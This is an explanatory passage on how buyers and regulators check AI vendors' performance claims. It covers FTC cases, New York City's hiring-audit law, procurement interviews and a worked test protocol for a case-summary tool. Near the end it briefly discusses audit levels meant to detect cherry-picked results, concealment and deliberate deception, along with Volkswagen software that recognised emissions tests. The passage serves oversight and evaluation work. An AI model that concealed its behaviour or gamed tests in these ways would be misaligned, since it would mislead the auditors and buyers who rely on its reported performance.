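The FTC's case against Workado is easier to assess because both sides took their figures from the same published test. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that predicts whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material.

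According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado did not build or train the model. Students in Norway developed it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results.

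The 98.3% figure came from academic text. On non-academic text, which Workado's customers mostly submitted, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written passages. Workado did no testing of its own, even though its advertisements named Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used to produce training text. The invented reseller in the lease example made the same mistake by advertising a real score that belonged to something it wasn't selling.

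The FTC's April 2025 announcement mislabelled one of these figures, calling 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it correctly identified. If the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts and both percentages came from the same run, then out of 1,000 texts the model correctly identified 266 of the 500 AI texts and 479 of the 500 human ones. It would have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. The difference would matter to a teacher worried about false accusations, but neither figure supports the 98.3% claim for marketing copy.

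### IntelliVision and undefined words

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other companies, and its parent company used the software in home security products. IntelliVision told trade customers that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on "millions of faces".

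IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, the US standards institute, for independent benchmarking at various points in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST had published the results. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* cites the false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. On that measure, none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 best in December 2023. Error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. The company had trained its algorithms on pictures of about 100,000 people, which it had altered to make more versions.

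Any customer could have looked up the NIST results before buying. IntelliVision made its claim for years, even though public third-party testing made it easy to disprove.

The charge about bias raised a harder question, because people disagree about what an unbiased system is. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), who later became the FTC's chairman, declined to choose a definition. He argued that a seller who means something specific by "bias" must say so or be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups.

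This reasoning could extend to hallucination rates. A vendor might advertise "a 2% hallucination rate" without mentioning that the test covered only summaries. If buyers could reasonably take the figure to include questions answered without a source text, the vendor might have to show that it holds for those too. None of these four cases tested that point. Ferguson was writing about one complaint, but the argument rests on FTC policy statements from 1984, so it was not invented for AI.

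### Evolv and a report sold as independent

The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its walk-through weapons scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. By then the scanners were in more than 800 schools. In October 2022 a seven-inch knife reportedly got past a scanner, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

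Evolv's two main promises might both have been true, but at different scanner settings. If half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 bags each morning, which removes most of the advantage over a metal detector. A useful claim would have given the share of weapons detected and the false alarm rate at the same setting. The FTC also disputed that the product was anything more than a metal detector. In its complaint, as quoted by Inside Global Tech, the agency called "weapons detection" in this case "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners respond only to metal.

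The other charge concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv advertised it as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If so, the report would have looked like third-party evidence in a school's compliance file even though the seller had influenced both the test and the write-up. Evolv denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

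### What the companies must now be able to prove

The settlements allow accuracy claims but set conditions for making them. The Evolv terms are in the court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and the Workado terms are in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025).

| Company | Evidence needed for future claims | Duties to customers or the public | Duration |
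|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | A defined metric and disclosed method, or an independent auditor's findings | Disclose limitations and possible harms | 5 years |
| Workado | Competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness | Post a description of the evidence on the product's web page; notify eligible customers | 20 years |
| IntelliVision | Competent and reliable testing, with all of it documented | None | 20 years |
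| Evolv | Competent and reliable evidence, considered alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence | Let certain schools cancel their contracts | Permanent |

In the IntelliVision and Evolv orders, "competent and reliable" means that qualified people did the work objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The orders set no sample size or minimum score, and the companies may do the testing themselves. This standard works well for face recognition, which has established test methods. It would be harder to apply to severe hallucinations in hospital summaries if, as Pieces said, the field has no agreed way to classify them.

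The FTC's order for IntelliVision has the most detailed record-keeping rules. The company must document the dates and results of all tests, the method, the number of images and of different people in them, and anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". A vendor under such an order could still test ten variants and advertise the best score, but it would have to keep the other nine results, which the FTC could demand. Customers have no right to demand them, so Workado's duty is more useful to them, because Workado must post its description no later than a day after making a claim.

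### Settlements that follow the sale

These cases consist of allegations and settlements, with no findings after a trial. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, which is a much lower standard than proof. IntelliVision and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. Anyone could compare Workado's claim with the students' results, or IntelliVision's with NIST's tables, but the Texas announcement cites an investigation without giving its measurements. The four cases are also weak evidence of how common false claims are, because authorities choose which companies to pursue.

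Enforcement mostly came late for existing customers. IntelliVision had made some of its claims since late 2018, and the FTC acted in December 2024. Workado stopped advertising 98% accuracy in June 2024, and the FTC gave final approval to its order against the company in 2025. Deceptive-marketing law applies to claims a company has already made, and no authority had to approve these figures before the sale. Someone first has to suspect that a figure is wrong, and investigators then have to obtain the vendor's evidence or find a better test. A federal agency may be able to act sooner under its own contract if the contract makes the vendor's disclosures material to payment, as the White House memo recommends.

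Even a successful case may not get buyers their money back. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021 that the section of the FTC Act used against Evolv allows only orders about future conduct. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could therefore cancel them and stop paying, but got no refunds. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional ones more than 45 days after their first. A pilot could reasonably be expected to reveal false alarms, but it is less clear why buying 15 scanners at once would.

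The commissioners disagreed about even this limited remedy. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but not the right to cancel, while Ferguson supported both but said the cancellation right was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Many schools may not have wanted that right. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools were keeping the scanners, though an investment fund affiliated with Hunterbrook stood to gain if Evolv's shares rose.

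None of the four settlements required a payment, though the FTC does sometimes get money in such cases. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000. A company that breaks a final FTC order risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But a vendor may face little beyond legal fees and bad publicity for a first false claim, which is a weak deterrent if the claim wins multi-year contracts.

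In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that burden AI innovation. That case concerned how customers might misuse the tool rather than its accuracy. A month after the plan came out, the FTC still approved a final order against Workado over an unsupported accuracy figure.

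## Audits and interviews on how buyers and regulators check claims

The four enforcement cases involve claims that authorities singled out. Researchers have studied how buyers and regulators check claims in ordinary business by searching employers' websites, reading published audits, interviewing auditors and purchasing staff, and trying to certify a system themselves. Much of this work concerns one New York City law on hiring software.

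### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

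The audit compares how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. It does not test whether the tool picks good employees. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws apply.

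The law requires a published bias audit by an outsider, which is the kind of measurement critics of self-reported scores often ask for. Unlike a benchmark, a bias audit has no fixed set of tasks.

### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After follow-up emails, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or restaurants.

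The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does, so the low count doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Two companies could use the same software, give its score different weight and have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one.

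Disclosure theory predicts that bad results will stay hidden under these conditions, and the incentives also favor hiding them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit with poor ratios could help someone sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective publication would explain the difference, though Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove it from their data.

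A later and larger collection looks less favourable to the tools. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered 116 audits from 44 reports and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be reconciled with the earlier result because each report contains many ratios. If a report had 30 ratios and each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. An employer could still truthfully advertise that 98% of its ratios were at least 0.8.

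### The data behind the ratios

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data, and the rest did not make the source clear. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits can satisfy a requirement to post a number without measuring anything about the tool.

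Historical data can also fail to reflect how a particular employer uses a tool. Auditors may pool records from several companies that use the same tool but may set different cut-off scores for advancing a candidate. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

Missing information caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the ratios left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

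s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 40 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.21.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for a document that employers offer as evidence of fairness.

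Some vendors drew strong conclusions from these audits anyway. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another audit used only test data and displayed every result in green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

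### Auditors depend on vendors and employers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. They found that auditors could do the arithmetic easily but struggled to get the data. Local Law 144 places duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records an auditor needs. Vendors cited trade secrets and sensitive data as reasons not to share them, and non-disclosure agreements with employers also limited access. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get what the audit required.

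Employers' own records were sometimes almost as poor. One employer had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules forbid. The city also gave little guidance on which records to sample, and one interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

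Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point to the same gap in the rules, which let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Auditors disagreed about whether they could advise a client and still count as independent, and some early audits came from another department of the employer being audited.

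Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, and several interviewees sell services that would be worth more under stricter rules. Some of the researchers also belonged to organisations that had commented publicly on the draft rules. But the auditors had little to gain from admitting how easily an auditor could rig a result.

### The state's review of the city's enforcement

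The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in the subject because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The law firm DLA Piper gives the same counts in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

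DLA Piper reports that the city's reviewers did not use the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so even a careful review could not have caught an employer that did not publish a bad audit.

For those employers, the city relied mainly on complaints. State auditors tested the complaint line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Complaints would be an unreliable way to find violations even if the phone line worked, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them or whether the law covers it.

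Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department had hardly looked for violations, so the lack of evidence is a poor defence, though the Comptroller's 17 findings were also only potential violations.

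Enforcement may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making as an early focus and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, McDonough (2026) reports on a separate state audit, which found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI.

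### City staff who buy AI

Local Law 144 relies on employers knowing that they are using an automated tool, but city purchasing staff often don't know that they are buying one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh (2024) interviewed 17 employees of six US cities with populations from under 50,000 to over a million. Most of them found it difficult to tell when a purchase involved AI. The researchers sent interim findings to the White House budget office in April 2024.

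Vendors added AI features to word processors and other office programs the city already had through updates, without notifying anyone, and the staff responsible for AI learned of them when a user noticed. In another case, a city hired a company to grade the condition of its streets so it could decide where to spend construction money. The city discovered that an AI model had produced the grades only after a council member noticed that they favoured some of the wealthiest districts. Nobody had reviewed the model because the contract was for a professional service rather than software.

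Cities also acquire AI outside the formal purchasing process, through donations, research partnerships, purchasing cards and contracts too small to need full review. Some use "piggyback" contracts, which let one government buy on terms that another has negotiated. Rules that attach disclosure requests to a formal solicitation, as the White House memo M-26-04 does for federal agencies, would do little for acquisitions made without one.

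Even when staff know they are buying AI, they may not be able to question the vendor. Interviewees wanted to ask hard questions but worried about damaging relations with companies whose software the city depended on. Expertise was also split between staff. One city's chief data officer knew that data could be biased but did not specialise in bias, while the diversity staff who did were not technologists.

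One city with a large Vietnamese population bought a translation tool after the vendor assured it that the tool had been trained and tested on Vietnamese. That may well have been true, but the tool performed poorly because it had not been trained on the dialect residents spoke. The city needed to ask which speakers the test data came from, but that question is obvious only to someone who knows both the residents and how such tests work.

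Another city paid vendors for small trials that lasted weeks or months and gave them no access to its data systems. During one trial, a chatbot for residents hallucinated before the city had committed to a long contract. The interviewees still wanted standard public benchmarks for licence-plate readers, voice recognition and translation, because vendors' separate tests made it hard to compare products.

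The findings come from only 17 interviewees, so they show that these problems occur in some American cities but not how often. None of the studies described here measured how often a benchmark score decided a purchase, and interviews are a poor way to find out, since staff may not remember or know what decided it. Researchers could instead collect evaluators' score sheets from past tenders and recalculate the results without the points awarded for benchmarks. If a bid won by 86 points to 84 and had received five more points than its rival for its benchmark results, those results decided the contract. This method would miss card purchases and donations, which have no score sheets.

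### Forms and compliance checkers

Some governments have tried to make up for missing expertise with standard forms. The GovAI Coalition, which grew out of work by the city of San José and had over 400 public servants as members by April 2024, publishes an AI FactSheet for vendors to complete. The form covers training data, test data, performance metrics, bias and the conditions in which the system works poorly. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a similar "applied model card" for medical products.

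A form like this lists the test data next to the score, so the city that bought the translation tool could have used it to ask about dialects. But the vendor fills in the form, so it is first-party evidence like any other model card. The buyer still needs someone to check the answers or request the underlying test report.

Vendors can also use online tools that claim to assess compliance with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of them. Most are questionnaires, but one, COMPL-AI, converts a model's benchmark results into compliance scores for principles in the Act. The Act sets no required score like the 90% that the city's procurement officer had for comparison, so whoever designs the conversion has to decide what compliance score each benchmark result gets.

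Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaire tools and studied the 48 resulting reports. The reports often gave a risk level without establishing whether the user was the system's provider or deployer, which determines most of the user's duties. Many tools also covered robustness and cybersecurity less consistently than risk classification. The researchers' warning of a "false sense of compliance" is reasonable, but they did not study the tools' users, so they did not observe whether anyone was misled.

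### Researchers certify their own system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a trial of self-assessment on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation that changes a film according to the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt the model and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They then improved the model and reassessed it.

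| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four emotions | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (0 is certain; 1.39 is an even split among four answers) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The original model was about twice as accurate as guessing, but its confidence and entropy showed that it rated all four emotions as almost equally likely. Autischer and colleagues had to run tests to find this, because the existing documentation reported little besides accuracy. They also found that the training pictures had no labels for race, sex or age, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness. Self-assessment worked in the sense that the catalogue pushed the developers to look for problems and fix them.

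The second assessment shows the weakness of letting developers judge the result. Autischer and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as an improvement in reliability. But if the figures are averages over the same test images, the improved model is about 10 points more confident than its accuracy justifies. The original model was underconfident, and either error can mislead a user. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of images, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the change of test.

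The model's accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over and more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues documented this as a known limitation but still concluded that the model met the fairness criteria, partly because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the model was used for anything else. That may be sensible for an art exhibition, but a vendor could use the same argument to dismiss poor results for any group.

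The researchers covered only two of the catalogue's six areas and said that passing does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, where self-assessment is not yet an option.

### Compliance records used as evaluations

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that buyers should not compare products using records that regulators collect for other purposes. Their example is California's requirement that companies testing self-driving cars report "disengagements", events in which the automated system stops driving. The reports describe each company's testing, but companies chose different roads, vehicles and conditions. A company with a better system than its competitors could easily report more disengagements if it tested on harder streets.

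Federal crash reports have a similar problem, because they count crashes without recording how far the cars drove. Complaint counts for the lease tools could mislead in the same way. Suppose a city's records contain 12 complaints about one product and 30 about another. If the first product processed 1,000 leases and the second 10,000, the second would have the lower complaint rate, at 0.3% compared with 1.2%. Even that comparison would be unreliable if staff gave the second product only the simple leases.

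Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data. The contract would state what ability they mean to compare, how many opportunities for failure each system had, where the conclusion applies, how events entered the records, and who controlled the data. Their position paper reports no new measurements and does not test whether such contracts would prevent bad comparisons. Lin and colleagues do not discuss Local Law 144, but their argument fits it. The law's audits were designed to disclose selection rates, and vendors used them to claim that their products were unbiased.

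Waymo's researchers could compare their cars' crashes with those of human drivers over 7.14 million miles because Waymo knew how far its cars had driven, which the public crash database does not record. Waymo had the best data but also the most to gain from a good result. Excluding the company that runs a system would not solve this problem. Lin and colleagues would keep such companies involved, but have them disclose their definitions and methods and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

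## What independent verification requires

An outsider can repeat a company's analysis only if somebody has recorded exactly what the company tested, and repeating it helps a buyer only if the test resembled the buyer's work. For one product and one use, a buyer can arrange both with a fairly short protocol and staff who know the work. Claims about a developer's unreleased models or internal practices are harder to verify because auditors need access the developer may not want to give.

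### Seven steps and the failures they prevent

Suppose a state agency reviews 40,000 disability benefit cases a year. It wants a tool that summarises each case file before a caseworker decides whether payments should continue. A vendor offers one with an advertised hallucination rate of 2%.

| Step | What the agency does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the use | Requires that at most 5% of summaries of renewal files contain a material error, and defines "material error" | A good score on some other task counts as proof |
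| Fix the version and configuration | Records the model version, instructions, document search, settings and number of tries | The vendor tests one system and delivers another |
| Draw held-out items from its own work | Picks closed files at random, one per claimant, that the vendor has never seen | The vendor has tuned the tool to the test, or the test is easier than the job |
| Check the judge against human labels | Has caseworkers mark summaries, then compares the judge's verdicts with theirs | The score reflects the judge's mistakes |
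| Set the sample size and pass mark in advance | Chooses 630 files and allows at most 22 bad summaries | Someone stops the test when the result looks good |
| Report the uncertainty and every attempt | Files the interval and the failed runs along with the final score | A lucky result looks like a better product |
| Retest after updates | Uses new files whenever the model, instructions or search changes | An old score covers a new product |

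Official guidance already contains much of this. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks also begins with the purpose of an evaluation and ends with analysis and reporting. According to TAIRC, OMB's purchasing memo M-25-22 says that agencies' continuing independent evaluations should use agency-defined data that resembles deployment data and is unavailable to the vendor. This supports Hickok's reading of the memo, although the general instruction to test applies only "to the greatest extent practicable".

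Agencies may find it hard to build on each other's tests. TAIRC reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies in April 2026. The agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from those purchases on matters such as testing and data rights.

### Deciding what the agency claims

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each AI-generated claim they use in decisions about people. The institution must state the claim, show that its measurements support it, and consider what could undermine it. It must also explain why the evidence applies to its own users and setting, how far staff may rely on the output, who answers challenges, and which changes would require new evidence.

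The medical examples also apply to disability files. A summary can present a suspicion as fact by changing "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", or make an open question look settled by leaving out a pending investigation. In one cited evaluation of 100 emergency department visits, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, though the average potential harm was low. A hospital that counted only hallucinations would have missed the omissions, which were more common.

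The agency therefore defines a material error as any unsupported statement, omission, or change in date or certainty that could alter a caseworker's decision. It also limits the claim about the tool to helping caseworkers prepare. If the tool adds that a claimant "seems uncooperative" because of three missed appointments, the agency should have the vendor remove that feature, because missed appointments could equally reflect illness or a lack of transport, and testing on more files would not show the reason.

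In their proposed Validity Case, Mukundan and colleagues specify what an institution should do after each possible finding. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution should reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is too thin, the institution should collect more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution should permit only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. This last step matters most to claimants, and ordinary product testing usually leaves it out. The Validity Case is still only a proposal, and they say that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

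### Running the test

The agency decides that the tool passes only if the test would rarely let through a tool with a true error rate of 5%. With that rule, a small sample mostly fails good tools:

| Files tested | Most bad summaries allowed | Chance that a tool with a true error rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 19% |
| 300 | 8 | 45% |
| 630 | 22 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

The agency settles on 630 files. Two caseworkers read each file and list the facts that matter before they see the tool's summary, so that it can't influence the list. They then grade the summary separately, and a third caseworker resolves disagreements. The tool runs in the agency's own cloud account under a contract that forbids the vendor to keep the files, because otherwise the held-out files would reach the vendor's servers on the first day.

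The caseworkers find material errors in 41 of the 630 summaries, or 6.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 9%. Twelve summaries contain unsupported statements, 32 have omissions, and three of these have both. The vendor's advertised rate for unsupported statements was accurate, since 12 out of 630 is 1.9%, but the tool fails because of its omissions.

Most of the omissions are in the longest files. The vendor changes how the tool divides those files and asks to be tested again. The agency draws 630 new files, because the vendor has now seen examples of the failures. This time 19 summaries have material errors, and the tool passes. A tool with a true error rate of 5% would pass one such test about 4.5% of the time, but with two attempts, it would pass at least once almost 9% of the time. The agency should therefore tell vendors in advance how many attempts they get.

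The evaluator can also use the 1,260 marked summaries to check a judge, which will make later tests cheaper. Suppose the judge flags 45 of the 60 bad summaries and passes 1,140 of the 1,200 good ones. Its measured sensitivity is 75% and its specificity 95%, but with only 60 bad summaries, the true sensitivity could be from about 63% to 84%.

Six months later the vendor replaces the underlying model. The agency runs the new version on 2,000 files, and the judge flags 190 summaries, or 9.5%. If the error rate were still 3%, the judge should have flagged about 7%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimated error rate of roughly 6.4%. That estimate is uncertain, partly because the judge may have different error rates on the new model's summaries, but it is high enough for the agency to keep the old version until people have read a sample. The contract has to allow this, and TAIRC notes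 that M-25-22 encourages agencies to provide for a return to the earlier version when a new one fails performance standards.

If each reader needs 45 minutes per file and costs $50 an hour, the two rounds cost about $94,500. Without the test, the agency would have bought the first version. At 40,000 files a year, reducing the rate of bad summaries from 6.5% to 3.0% prevents about 1,400 of them in the first year, at about $68 each.

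### Errors in the audit

The agency can also make mistakes in its own test, and some mistakes produce perfectly plausible numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for them in a common type of audit, which makes small changes to benchmark questions and checks that the score moves only when it should. They audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded the faults in their own software. Among them were the following:

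- One program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program never read the new labels. On two benchmarks, the "changed" questions were identical to the originals.
- A text-matching program could read only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness, and marked the other 56% wrong.
- A model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model was actually choosing the stereotype almost every time.
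- While repairing an earlier fault, the researchers introduced a new one. The scorer searched the 50 most likely tokens for two target words, found neither in most cases, and fell back on a default answer.

Li and colleagues propose six checks, including confirming that each change reaches the scoring program and that the model beats a trivial baseline before anyone interprets its result. They also want auditors to publish a log of the errors they found, showing the score that readers would have seen without each correction and how much the correction changed it. The log is more useful for procurement, because buyers can't tell from a clean final report whether the auditors fixed ten faults or never looked for any.

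The evidence is one case study with 200 questions per benchmark, so it doesn't show how often audits go wrong. None of the ten results could have reached the top category, because two of the six checks were not fully implemented.

The benefits agency could catch some of these faults by planting errors. Staff could take 30 good summaries, add a false date or delete a diagnosis in each, and mix them in with the rest to see how many of the altered summaries the readers and the judge catch. If the readers and the judge catch only 12, the agency should distrust a low error rate based on their reviews.

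### How much access auditors need

The agency used only black-box access, which means it sent files to the model and read the summaries that came out, without looking inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little for many purposes. With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They may also need outside-the-box access, the paper's term for access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

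Verifiers should have the kind of access that suits the claim they are checking. Black-box testing suits the agency because its claim is about ordinary files, and it can supply thousands of them. The same testing would be poor evidence that the model will never help someone make a weapon, because testers may not think of the few inputs that matter. It also cannot show how many versions the developer tried before publishing the best score.

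Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, turn this into four levels of assurance for the developers of the most capable models:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually weeks; testing through an interface, with some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policy and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 |
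| 2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, interviews, partial access to internals | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to the models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

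They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable, level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most to anyone who relies on reported scores. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. A vendor could truthfully advertise a level 1 audit as an "independent audit" even though it would not have caught the best-of-ten problem or the replaced lease model. Buyers should therefore ask for the audit's level and scope as well as the auditor's name. Even with a level 4 audit of the developer, the benefits agency would not know whether a summary omits a diagnosis.

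Trade secrets are a serious objection to the deeper levels, but less so to tests like the agency's, because grading a model's summaries of disability files doesn't reveal how the model works. The White House memo M-26-04 advises agencies not to demand model weights where practicable. TAIRC suggests confidential annexes, controlled testing environments and narrow audit rights for truly sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues would let a few auditors see such material on the company's premises under strict non-disclosure terms.

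### Sealed tests and road tests

NIST's face recognition tests show how well third-party testing can work when the tester has the product. Developers send finished software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers using images that developers never see. This keeps the same images secret for years. NIST publishes the results by name, so customers could have checked IntelliVision's claims.

Language models are harder to test the way NIST tests face recognition, because few leading developers will hand a model to an outside laboratory. Testers usually send their questions to the developer's servers instead, where the developer could in principle record them. Face recognition is also easier to score, because whether two pictures show the same person has a clear answer. Even so, NIST tests an algorithm rather than an installed product, so a building manager still doesn't know how well it will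 work with a badly placed camera in a dark lobby.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test, which followed a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Europe has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

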